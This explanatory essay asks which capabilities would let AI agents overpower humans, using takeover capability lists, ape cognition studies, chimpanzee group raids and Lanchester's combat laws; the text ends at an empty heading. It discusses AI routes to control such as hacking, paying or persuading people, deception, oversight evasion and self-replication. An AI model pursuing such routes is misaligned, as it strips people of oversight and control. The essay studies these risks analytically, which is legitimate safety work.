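# Which capabilities would let artificial agents overpower humans: world-modelling, physical competence or social cooperation

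## The question and the three capabilities

Humans decide how much forest chimpanzees keep and which of them live in zoos or laboratories. Chimpanzees have no comparable control over humans, although *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution* (O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues, 2017) reports that their muscles perform about 1.5 times as well as human muscles, pound for pound. Strength alone therefore does not determine which species controls the other. If a group of artificial intelligence (AI) agents ever overpowered humans, which advantage would have decided it? The agents might predict the world better, have greater physical skill and force, or cooperate better.

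Explanations of human dominance mostly appeal to intellect or cooperation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom credits intellect. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machine intelligence, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. The historian Yuval Noah Harari credits cooperation in *Why humans run the world* (2015). He would bet on the chimpanzee if he and one chimpanzee had to survive on a lone island, but he expects 1,000 humans to beat 1,000 chimpanzees easily. He argues that chimpanzees cooperate only with individuals they know personally, while humans cooperate with countless strangers because they believe in the same money, laws and nations.

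Part of this disagreement is about what caused what. Oxford University Press's page for Bostrom's book traces both technology and complex social organisation to the human brain, which makes cooperation a product of intellect. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that brains explain so much. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the book, he objects that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without such a gain in power. Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, credit a combination of reasoning and cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

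### What counts as overpowering

Overpowering a group means gaining lasting control over what it can do, against its will. Killing, coercing people and taking over the group's institutions can all achieve this. Raiders who kill fifty people and then leave have not overpowered a community, because they don't control it. Control also doesn't require harm, since the leaders of a bloodless coup may control a whole country without injuring anyone.

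Outcompeting a group also differs from overpowering it, though it can end just as badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AI to an invasive species, which outcompetes a native species in its own niche and leaves it with a diminished role, if it survives at all. The paper adds that human activity is now causing an unintended mass extinction. In such cases the winner takes the habitat, the customers or the energy supply without needing to control what the loser does. The winner overpowers the loser when the loser tries to change the outcome and the winner can stop it.

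People may also hand over control voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by over 100 experts, separates "active" loss of control from the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control erodes. A voluntary handover is not overpowering as long as people can reverse it, but it becomes overpowering if they want control back and the agents stop them from getting it. Consent that the agents obtained through deception does not count here.

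The safety report's term "loss of control" covers slightly different cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that copied itself to thousands of servers and then did nothing might fit that description without having overpowered anybody. The question here is whether agents could overpower humans, not whether they would want to.

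### Three capabilities

An agent, in what follows, is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal over several steps. World-modelling is the ability to predict how the world, including the people in it, will respond to one's actions, and to plan with those predictions. At its core is a function. Given a state *s* (how things stand now) and an action *a*, a world model returns the probability of each possible next state *s′*:

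*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

A cyclist approaches a junction on a wet road while a van waits to turn. The state includes her speed, the wet surface and the van. If she keeps pedalling, her model might predict a 95% chance that the driver lets her pass and a 5% chance that he pulls out. If she brakes, it might predict with near certainty that she loses ten seconds. To plan, she runs the model for each action open to her, feeds the predicted states back in to look further ahead, and picks the sequence of actions that best serves her goal. Much of what she has to predict is another person's behaviour, and the same is true for anyone planning to defeat a rival group.

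*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that AI researchers use "world model" for several kinds of system, including generative video models and learned simulators. It also stresses that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose, so the cyclist can ignore the colour of the van.

An agent may have a world model even if nobody built one into it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs almost as well as possible on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, some of which take several steps. An observer who knows the agent's goals can reconstruct that model from its choices. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability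 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to environments that are partly hidden or random, and shows that goals with just two subgoals are enough for the reconstruction.

If these proofs carry over to messier settings, every broadly competent agent has some world model, and the useful comparison is how good those models are and what they cover. An agent that has mastered a strategy game has a model of that game, but it may have a very poor model of an army or a parliament.

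Physical competence is the ability to act on matter directly, through strength, dexterity, weapons or machines under one's own control. The phrase "under one's own control" matters because an agent can often get things moved, built or destroyed without this ability. Bengio and colleagues use the word "affordances" for the range of actions open to an agent. They say that a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has none, however intelligent that person is. An AI system without good robots would be much better placed. They suggest it could pay individuals or companies to carry out tasks, covertly influence leaders, or hack critical infrastructure.

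When an agent pays somebody to drive a crane, it has access to the crane, but the driver has the physical competence and can refuse. Hacked machines are a borderline case, because an intruder may control a power station for an hour but loses control if engineers can cut the connection and operate the plant by hand. A simple test is to ask who could stop the machine.

Social cooperation is the ability of many agents to act together, divide work, learn from one another and win allies. It includes two skills, and AI systems could have either without the other. The first is cooperation among the agents themselves. AI systems might be unusually good at this, since a system can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow, and the copies can exchange information at high bandwidth. The second is recruiting outsiders, which here mostly means getting humans to help. Copies that coordinate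 perfectly might still fail to persuade any soldiers to join them.

### Where the capabilities run together

Theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, belongs under both world-modelling and social cooperation. An agent uses it to predict people, and uses those predictions to coordinate with them or win them over. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution*, which reviews accounts of how humans came to depend on thinking for their survival, places mind-reading among the skills and motives that make people collaborate. In a contest, an agent could use the same insight into a rival's intentions to plan an ambush or form an alliance, so which capability should be credited depends on how the agent used the insight.

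A weapon is hard to assign to a single capability. In a fight, a knife adds to its owner's physical competence, even if the owner could not have invented it. But somebody had to work out how to make it, and others had to pass the method on. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes how even dinner forks and paper clips went through a series of worse versions before one design prevailed. The paper argues that modest individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

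Its most telling example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide but becomes edible after thorough leaching and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste are harmful over the long run, so a clever cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong when eating it. In this case, the tradition works better than the cook's own model of the world. But traditions also have drawbacks. In Derex and Boyd's laboratory test of how well people infer a general rule about unfamiliar problems, information from others both helped and hindered participants.

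For a historical case, it makes sense to ask what decided the encounter and, separately, how the winners got that advantage. If guns decided a battle, and only one side had them because of centuries of shared learning, physical competence still explains the victory, while cooperation and world-modelling explain why that side had guns.

### Two existing lists

Bostrom's book names six "cognitive superpowers" that could matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each is for:

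- intelligence amplification, to improve its own intelligence
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and again to escape
- technology research, to create military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, to earn money that it can spend on the takeover

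An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control in a table they describe as non-exhaustive. Agentic capabilities cover acting autonomously, planning, delegating and using tools. Deception means systematically producing false beliefs in others, and persuasion means convincing others to act or believe in a certain way. They list theory of mind separately. Situational awareness means using information about oneself and one's circumstances, such as the fact that one is being tested. Oversight evasion means getting around or disabling monitoring, and autonomous replication and adaptation means creating or maintaining copies or variants of oneself.

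Sorted by the three capabilities, with cooperation split in two, the lists look like this. Some placements are debatable.

| | Bostrom's superpowers | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| World-modelling | Intelligence amplification, strategizing | Planning (within agentic capabilities), situational awareness, theory of mind |
| Physical competence | No entry, though technology research could supply weapons | No entry |
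| Cooperation among the agents | No entry | Delegation (within agentic capabilities); replication could supply partners |
| Recruiting or misleading outsiders | Social manipulation | Persuasion, deception, theory of mind |
| Ways to gain resources or freedom to act | Hacking, economic productivity | Oversight evasion, replication |

Neither list has a separate entry for strength or dexterity, or for the ability of many agents to work together. The obvious explanation for Bostrom's omission of cooperation is that the takeover scenario in the summary involves a single AI, which improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly. A group of agents, unlike a single one, would have to prevent conflict among its members before it could use its other strengths.

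A third list comes closer to including cooperation. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay about the point at which humanity would have lost, names accurate prediction of people and groups, social skills that include delegation and coalition building, and robust planning and resource acquisition over years. It sets a lower bar than Bostrom does, since the AI has to outdo the best groups of humans at real-world strategy rather than everyone else combined. Bengio and colleagues set no bar in the safety report. They write that experts disagree about what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require, although the scenarios would need several capabilities to work together over extended periods. No one has tested which capabilities would be enough, and past conflicts are one of the few sources of evidence.

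### What a matched comparison can show

A matched comparison is a case in which two sides are roughly equal in some capabilities and differ in another, so the outcome is evidence about the effect of the one that differs. Suppose two armies have similar weapons and similar knowledge of the terrain, and the better organised army wins. This is evidence that organisation can decide the outcome between armies of that kind. Weapons may still have mattered, since both sides had them and their effects may have cancelled out. An army without any might have lost at once. The result also may not hold for armies whose weapons are far from equal. Real cases are never perfectly matched, and luck, disease or familiarity with the ground may have contributed to the outcome.

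Harari's contest is a thought experiment in which the individual humans and chimpanzees stay the same, but changing their numbers changes the expected winner. This is a good argument that cooperation matters. It is a weaker argument against the importance of intellect, because the ability to cooperate with strangers through shared beliefs may itself depend on a human brain. Harari also predicts the outcomes rather than measuring them.

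A capability is necessary if no group could win without it, and sufficient if a group with enough of it would win whatever else it lacked. Matched comparisons cannot establish either claim, but a single case can refute one. A capability was not necessary if a winner lacked it, and a given level of it was not sufficient if a group with that much still lost.

Between these extremes, the question is how capabilities combine. Two capabilities are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Suppose we could score each side from 0 to 10 on world-modelling, physical competence and cooperation, in that order. A side's power might be the sum of its scores if the three are substitutes, or the product if they are complements, in which case a zero on any one would leave it with no power.

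A side with scores of 5, 5 and 6 beats a side with 5, 5 and 5 whether power is the sum of the scores (16 to 15) or their product (150 to 125), so the result of this close contest doesn't show which rule is right. Against the same opponent, a side with 10, 0 and 6 wins by 16 to 15 if power is a sum but loses by 0 to 125 if it is a product. Lopsided cases, in which one side excels at one capability and lacks another, therefore deserve as much attention as well-matched ones, even though it is harder to tell which difference produced the result.

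The difficulty with AI agents is that they might use one capability to obtain another. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* points out that an AI that is bad at physically solving a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a human to solve it. Similarly, a commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* says that an AI with an extreme talent for social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help amplify its intelligence, instead of doing so alone. Agents might therefore start without a capability they will need in a confrontation, provided that they could buy, build or borrow it in between and that the people who supplied it did not take it back.

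## Human children and apes on the same tests

Humans and chimpanzees differ in body, brain, numbers and technology, so human control over chimpanzees doesn't by itself show which difference matters. Psychologists narrow the comparison by giving both species the same tasks. They usually test young children, because adults have learned so much from other people. These experiments don't test whether one species can overpower the other, but they indicate which abilities the two share and which set humans apart early in life. The results bear on the disagreement between Bostrom, who credits human intellect, and Harari, who credits cooperation.

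### The primate cognition test battery

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children. The chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21, lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesia. The children, from a German city, were two and a half years old. They had been talking for about a year but were still years away from reading and school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, spread over several days.

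Ten of the tasks were about objects. Participants had to keep track of a hidden reward after the experimenter moved it, choose the larger of two quantities, work out from a noise where a reward was hidden, or use a stick to reach a reward. The other six tasks were about other individuals. Participants watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves, interpreted cues to a hiding place, followed a person's gaze, and inferred what somebody was trying and failing to do.

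Herrmann and colleagues call the first set "physical" cognition, but it consists of thinking about objects, so it belongs under world-modelling rather than physical competence. The theory-of-mind tasks in the social set partly belong there too. These are the shares of correct responses that Herrmann and colleagues report:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
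| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. Readers can compare species within a row, but not one row with another, because participants could succeed by guessing on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

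The social score is the average of three parts, and one of them, social learning, accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees, though it had only three trials. Without it, the children would still lead by about 20 percentage points. On one social task, pointing at a cup to get a hidden reward, all three species did about equally well.

Children and chimpanzees also differed widely on individual causality tasks, although they tied overall. The children did better when they had to make a judgment before touching anything, for example by 85% to 61% on the task with the noise. But 74% of the chimpanzees pulled in a reward with a stick, compared with 23% of the children. These differences roughly cancel out in the average, so the tie doesn't mean that the two species understood causes in the same way.

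### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

Herrmann and colleagues take the uneven result as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If humans simply had more general intelligence, with better memory and faster learning for every purpose, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin in both domains. The hypothesis instead holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and working out what they are thinking, and that these skills appear very early. Children then use them to absorb the language, tools and knowledge of their group, and most other distinctively human abilities follow from that. Herrmann and colleagues even predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of these abilities.

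Where Bostrom derives social organisation from intellect, this hypothesis derives much of what an adult knows about the world from early social skills.

Herrmann and colleagues also raise an alternative that fits their data. Because the children did better on the causality tasks that required no active tool use, humans might specialise in understanding unseen causes in general. Other people's wishes and beliefs would then be one kind of unseen cause. If so, humans start out with an advantage in world-modelling, and their social skill is one consequence of it. The researchers answer that this understanding may have evolved first for dealing with other minds and spread to objects later. That is plausible, but scores from living children and apes can't show which came first.

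According to the same paper, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because humans have bred them to live in human cultures. Yet dogs don't control chimpanzees or people, so skill at reading human signals is not enough to make a species powerful. The social ability that matters must include something else, such as building on what others have learned.

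### A puzzle box with three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build on one another's solutions. They used a box that opened in three stages. Pushing a door sideways exposed a chute with a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children got increasingly attractive stickers. Two individuals could work on the box at once, and the rest of the group could watch.

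The children were three and four years old and attended nurseries in Scotland. Fifteen of the 35 reached the third stage, although each group had the box for only two and a half hours. Four groups of chimpanzees at a research centre in Texas, 33 animals in all, had the box for 30 hours each. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four more reached the second. Dean and colleagues then trained one female in each of four further groups to solve the whole box, but the females' example did not help the others much. They also tested capuchins, small monkeys from Central and South America. In 53 hours, two capuchins reached the second stage and none reached the third.

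Dean and colleagues also counted 23 clear cases of teaching among the children, such as telling another child which button to push, and 215 cases in which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no teaching and no voluntary gifts of food among the chimpanzees or capuchins. Chimpanzee mothers took food from their offspring more often than the offspring took it from them. Only the children tended to copy the action they had just seen.

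Among the children, those who received more help got further. The stage a child reached correlated at 0.60 with the instruction the child received, 0.54 with gifts and 0.41 with copying, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received teaching or gifts or had mostly copied what they saw. Seven of the eight who solved nothing had none of this support.

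The researchers checked several other possible explanations for the animals' poor results, and none fitted the data: that thieves discouraged the solvers, that dominant animals kept others away from the box, that nobody watched low-ranking inventors, or that the animals were content with carrots. Individuals who lost more food to thieves even tended to get further, probably because they had more food for thieves to take.

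Dean and colleagues argue that help caused the children's success rather than the other way round, since it isn't clear why solving the box would make other children teach or reward the solver. Their argument is reasonable, but a child who stayed close to the box could have received more help and also had more time to find the solution alone. The experiment had no group of children who worked alone.

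Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, found that children can reach the box's last stage with no social support. Help was therefore not necessary, although it may have made success faster or more common. The result also means that the box did not test cumulative culture in the strict sense, because one child could invent the whole solution. Some of the children's advantage over the chimpanzees may come from individual problem-solving, and so from world-modelling.

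The chimpanzees' failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner accepts that humans are much better at cumulative culture but doubts that the data show it is completely absent in chimpanzees. She says that chimpanzees can imitate and help others, and that there is suggestive evidence that they teach nut-cracking. But they take longer to invent a new behaviour, and others need more demonstrations to learn it, so thirty hours with an unfamiliar box might be too little time. Short experiments like these also can't show how techniques develop or disappear over generations.

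### Strength and memory

Chimpanzees outperform humans in strength. O'Neill and colleagues reviewed earlier strength tests and put chimpanzees' muscular performance at 1.5 times that of humans, pound for pound. They then measured the properties of chimpanzee muscle and built a computer model of a whole muscle. In the model, a chimpanzee muscle produced 1.35 times as much force and power in movement as a human muscle of similar size. The individual fibres were about equally strong in both species, but about 67% of the chimpanzees' fibres were fast-twitch fibres, which are powerful but tire quickly.

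UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee 'Super Strength' and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution* reports that chimpanzees have about twice as many fast-twitch muscle fibres as humans. Brian Umberger, one of the researchers, says humans gave up some strength and power for endurance, which is useful for travelling long distances. Physical competence therefore includes both strength and endurance, even without weapons or machines, and an animal strong enough to win a wrestling match may still lose a day-long chase.

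Direct tests of strength give less consistent results. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports that, in a pulling task, 42 humans were on average about half as strong as five chimpanzees and six macaques. *Jocks versus Geeks*, a commentary on that work, notes that the untrained animals beat university basketball players and professional climbers. It also warns that the species differ in how their muscle is distributed between arms and legs, in how well the apparatus suits their bodies, and perhaps in how hard they tried. *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers* cites an older test that found no difference in absolute strength. Chimpanzees are probably stronger for their size, but not several times stronger.

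The claim that they have better memories has less support. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen. In the hardest version of their memory test, five numerals appeared in random places for 210 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to search the screen, before white squares covered them. The participant then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered. Someone guessing would get this right once in 120 attempts on average.

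A young chimpanzee called Ayumu was correct about 79% of the time, and none of the nine university students who took the test came close. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed as the display time fell from 650 to 210 milliseconds, while the students' accuracy dropped. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have an extraordinary working memory for numerals, better than that of human adults.

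But Ayumu had practised, unlike the students. Cook and Wilson (2010) note that the chimpanzees trained on an easier version for about 200 trials a day, five or six days a week, and that only Ayumu reached this level. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise the test itself and found that their accuracy then matched his. The blogger Jason Collins recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that Cook and Wilson later trained two students who did better than Ayumu. The apparent difference between species was therefore mostly due to practice. Two people are enough to show that humans can match Ayumu, but not how many could.

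### Whether the apes had a fair test

Critics of the research on children and apes object that the two groups have had different experience with people. By the age of two and a half, a child has spent thousands of hours with people who point at things, look at them and hand them over. An ape in a sanctuary may know people well without having had anything like this experience.

Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, lists five differences between the typical conditions for children and apes in these tests. The children live in families, while the apes live in captivity. The children meet an experimenter of their own species in the same room, often with a parent beside them. The apes meet a human from behind a barrier, without their mothers. Both groups work with objects made for humans rather than apes.

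Boesch then reviewed 23 studies that compared humans with apes. Of the 16 that put a barrier in front of the apes but not the humans, 13 concluded that humans were superior, compared with one of the other seven. All ten studies that combined such barriers with a parent's presence found humans superior, while none of the five with neither did. Whether the apes faced a human experimenter made no clear difference. However, the studies also addressed different questions. If researchers were more likely to use barriers in tests where apes do badly anyway, the same pattern would appear even if the barriers had no effect.

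In Herrmann and colleagues' test battery, the children sat behind a plexiglas window, as some of the apes did, so the barrier explains less in this study. A parent sat with each child and was told not to help, but Boesch argues that such parents can still give unconscious cues. If general discomfort or a parent's cues explained the result, the children should also have outperformed the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but the chimpanzees did equally well on those.

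A lack of practice with human gestures is harder to dismiss, because it would lower the apes' scores on the social tasks but not on the physical ones, which is the pattern Herrmann and colleagues found. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) make this case at length in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. They list nine studies that claim a human advantage, including the Herrmann study, and say that in every one the children and the apes differed in surroundings, relevant experience, recruitment and test procedure.

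Leavens and colleagues describe one case in which experience seemed to remove the difference. An earlier study had found that children understood pointing better than apes did, but two of its apes, the orangutan Chantek and the chimpanzee Erika, had grown up in human surroundings and performed about as well as the children. Leavens and colleagues conclude that no sound study has yet shown an essential difference in how apes and humans use simple gestures, though they allow that a future one might. Two apes are a very small sample, but a sceptic about apes' natural abilities would not have predicted their scores.

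Tomasello and Call (2008) reply to Boesch that researchers control for most of these problems experimentally. They know of no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and say that human-raised apes may have more. They also see no evidence that Western middle-class children differ from other children in basic abilities at very early ages. The point about human-raised apes suggests that captivity did not hold the apes back, but it also supports the view of Leavens and colleagues that the right upbringing improves apes' skills.

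The puzzle box experiment avoids part of this dispute because the chimpanzees could learn from other chimpanzees, including four experts, and did not need to interpret a human gesture. But buttons and dials are still more familiar to a child in a nursery than to a chimpanzee. Dean and colleagues respond to the complaint about captivity by noting that long-term studies of wild chimpanzees had found no unambiguous cumulative culture either. So the evidence that humans are better at learning from one another's solutions is stronger than the evidence on reading gestures, which depends heavily on what the apes have experienced.

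### Toddlers and adults

Adults are the ones who clear forests and build zoos, and no result with toddlers directly shows what gives them that power. Wobber (2014) notes that most research had compared human children with adult apes, although differences between closely related species often arise from how they develop. The chimpanzees in the battery were ten years old on average, and a child of two and a half who matches them on physical tasks still has most of her mental development ahead of her.

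The equal scores therefore fit two explanations of why adult humans have far better models of the world than toddlers. Culture may account for most of the improvement, as children use their social skills to learn counting, maps and explanations that no one would invent alone. Or the human brain, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, may become better at reasoning as it matures, to some extent regardless of what the child learns from others. A clean test would compare adults who grew up with and without human culture, which would be unethical.

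How far adult apes fall short is less certain. Seed and Tomasello (2010) report that nearly all researchers agree that all primates perceive the same basic world of objects in space, but that they disagree more about whether nonhuman primates understand how events cause one another. Some of the doubts about apes rest on very few animals. Boesch (2020) argues in *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition* that *Folk Physics for Apes*, a book about how seven captive chimpanzees understood the physical world, can't support conclusions about the species.

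Working memory may be another limit. A 2022 review by Read and colleagues, summarised by Collins, put chimpanzees' working memory at about two items, similar to that of children aged four or five and below that of adults. If this is right, chimpanzees would find long plans difficult, because a planner has to keep one predicted step in mind while working out the next. They would also find it harder to learn many-step procedures from others, so the same limit could hold back both world-modelling and social learning.

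Adult humans can explain an illness by a germ they have never seen, or design a machine before any part of it exists. No experiment described here shows an ape doing anything comparable. Most people learned about germs from others, but somebody first had to work out that germs cause disease, and everyone else had to understand the explanation well enough to use it. Children's early lead in social learning is good evidence that cooperation matters to human power, but it doesn't show that world-modelling is unimportant, since adult humans are ahead of apes in both. Separating the effects of the two requires rivals whose individual abilities are more alike, such as chimpanzees fighting other chimpanzees.

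## Chimpanzees that attack in groups

Fights between chimpanzee communities come close to a matched comparison. Both sides have the same kind of body and brain, and neither uses weapons systematically, but the number of chimpanzees fighting together varies. Each community has its own territory, but its members rarely all travel together. They split into temporary parties that change through the day, so two parties that meet may differ greatly in size even if their communities do not.

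### Raids on other chimpanzees

When chimpanzee parties of similar size meet, they usually scream and charge at each other but do little damage, according to *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015). Raids are rarer and much more dangerous. Several chimpanzees quietly enter a neighbouring territory, look for a lone individual and attack it together. Often one holds the victim still while the others bite and hit it. *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees* (Watts and Mitani) reports that males tend to attack only when they greatly outnumber their targets.

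Chimpanzees that attack in groups can win land. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, an unusually large community killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008, including 13 who lived northeast of its territory. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22% (John Mitani and colleagues, 2010). *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ngogo females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's risk of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%.

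Wood and colleagues checked whether a better fruit supply could explain the change, but the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before. They think that the females had more to eat because they had more land, and that the weakened neighbours may have killed fewer infants. The study compares one community before and after the expansion, so something else that changed around 2009 could have contributed.

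As far as these results show, the neighbours lost land but survived as groups. But after a community at Gombe, in Tanzania, split in the 1970s, the males of one faction killed an adult female and all six males of the other within four years, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. A faction with no males left can hardly defend a territory, so this is the clearest case here of one group overpowering another. The case is disputed because the researchers at Gombe had been giving the chimpanzees food.

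Some anthropologists think that human interference causes much of this violence. Michael Wilson and colleagues argued in Nature in 2014 that the chimpanzees' own adaptive strategies explain it better. A critic answered, in Scientific American's *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, that the Nature report itself shows that killings between communities are quite rare. Ngogo is a difficult case for the interference theory because the forest is relatively undisturbed and no people live along the edge of the territory. What matters most here is who wins a raid, and that doesn't depend on why raids happen or how often.

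*Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that lethal aggression typically increases with the number of adult males and population density. Yet killings at Taï, in Ivory Coast, were consistently uncommon, even when the communities there were larger than they are now.

### Attacks on gorillas

Gorillas are much larger than chimpanzees, so a fight between the two species tests whether numbers can make up for size. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, describe two such fights in Loango National Park, Gabon. Between 2014 and 2018 they saw a community of about 45 chimpanzees meet gorillas nine times, always peacefully, and twice the two species fed in the same trees. The same community made both attacks in 2019.

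On 6 February, a party of 27 chimpanzees was returning from a long patrol in a neighbouring community's territory. The party split, and 18 of them came across about five gorillas: a silverback (a mature male), three adult females and an infant. The silverback charged an adolescent female chimpanzee and knocked her into the air. About nine male chimpanzees and at least one adult female then surrounded him, repeatedly jumping on and hitting him, until he retreated about 30 metres with the rest of his group. The chimpanzees had seized the infant, which died about 20 minutes later. Three chimpanzees were injured, one of them severely.

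On 11 December, 27 chimpanzees found seven gorillas in a tree. The silverback climbed down and fled, and the chimpanzees let him go. Several males surrounded a female gorilla and briefly pulled her infant away, but she got it back and escaped. Four males chased another female through the trees. She escaped too, but without her infant, which the chimpanzees killed. One adult female chimpanzee ate most of the body.

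In both cases, only infant gorillas died. The chimpanzees drove off a much larger animal for long enough to take its young, but they gained no lasting control over any gorilla group, let alone the species. Earlier surveys had estimated 1.2 to 1.4 gorillas per square kilometre in that part of the park, a slightly higher density than that of chimpanzees.

The chimpanzees probably won the first fight because they had more males, since the silverback had already shown that he could beat a single chimpanzee. He was the only adult male in his group, while the chimpanzee community had eleven, most of whom took part. Southern and colleagues note that, similarly, wolves sometimes kill adult black bears and hyenas sometimes kill lions, but only when they attack in coalitions.

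The second fight is weaker evidence. These gorillas were not used to people, and the silverback barked at the human observers three minutes before he fled. Southern and colleagues accept that the observers' presence may have helped the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees may also have been better at snatching an infant from its mother, because they regularly hunt monkeys and other animals, while gorillas eat mainly plants.

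### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two mathematical models of how much outnumbering an enemy helps in battle. Their results differ because they are based on different assumptions about how many fighters can take part at once.

Sides A and B have *A* and *B* fighters left at a given time. A fighter's effectiveness, *a* for side A and *b* for side B, is the rate at which that fighter puts opponents out of action. The starting numbers are *A*₀ and *B*₀.

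The linear law describes a series of duels, as in a narrow pass where only the front ranks can reach each other. If *L* duels are going on at any moment, the two sides lose fighters at these rates:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bL*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aL*

Since *L* is the same for both sides, it has no effect on the ratio of their losses. Side A wins if

*aA*₀ > *bB*₀

A side's fighting strength is therefore the average effectiveness of its fighters multiplied by their number. Extra fighters help because they can replace those who fall, but they do no damage while they wait.

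The square law describes a fight in which everyone can attack at once and several fighters can gang up on one opponent. Each side then loses fighters in proportion to the number of its enemies:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

*a*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *b*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

so side A wins if

*aA*₀² > *bB*₀²

A side's strength now depends on the square of its numbers. A side that doubles in size deals twice as much damage and can absorb twice as many losses, so its strength quadruples.

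If 200 fighters meet 100 equally effective ones under the square law, the 200 win and √(200² − 100²), or about 173, of them survive. If the same 200 arrive in ten separate groups of 20, and the 100 defeat each group before the next one comes, all 200 attackers are lost. Each group reduces the square of the defenders' number by 20², so √(100² − 10 × 20²), or about 77, of the defenders survive. If the 200 attack together but each defender is four times as effective as an attacker, the two sides have equal strength (200² = 4 × 100²) and the fight is a draw.

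The linear law gives different results in all three cases:

| 200 fighters against 100 | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| One body, equal fighters | The 200 win, 173 left | The 200 win, 100 left |
| Ten groups of 20, equal fighters | The 100 win, 77 left | The 200 win, 100 left |
| One body, each of the 100 four times as effective | Draw | The 100 win, 50 left |

Arriving together is decisive when fighters can gang up on an opponent, but makes no difference in a series of duels. Under the square law, splitting the 200 into ten groups reduces their combined strength from 40,000 to 4,000. Each of them would then have to be two and a half times as effective as an opponent to draw with the 100. Within limits, therefore, individual fighting ability and coordination can make up for each other.

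### How well the laws fit real fights

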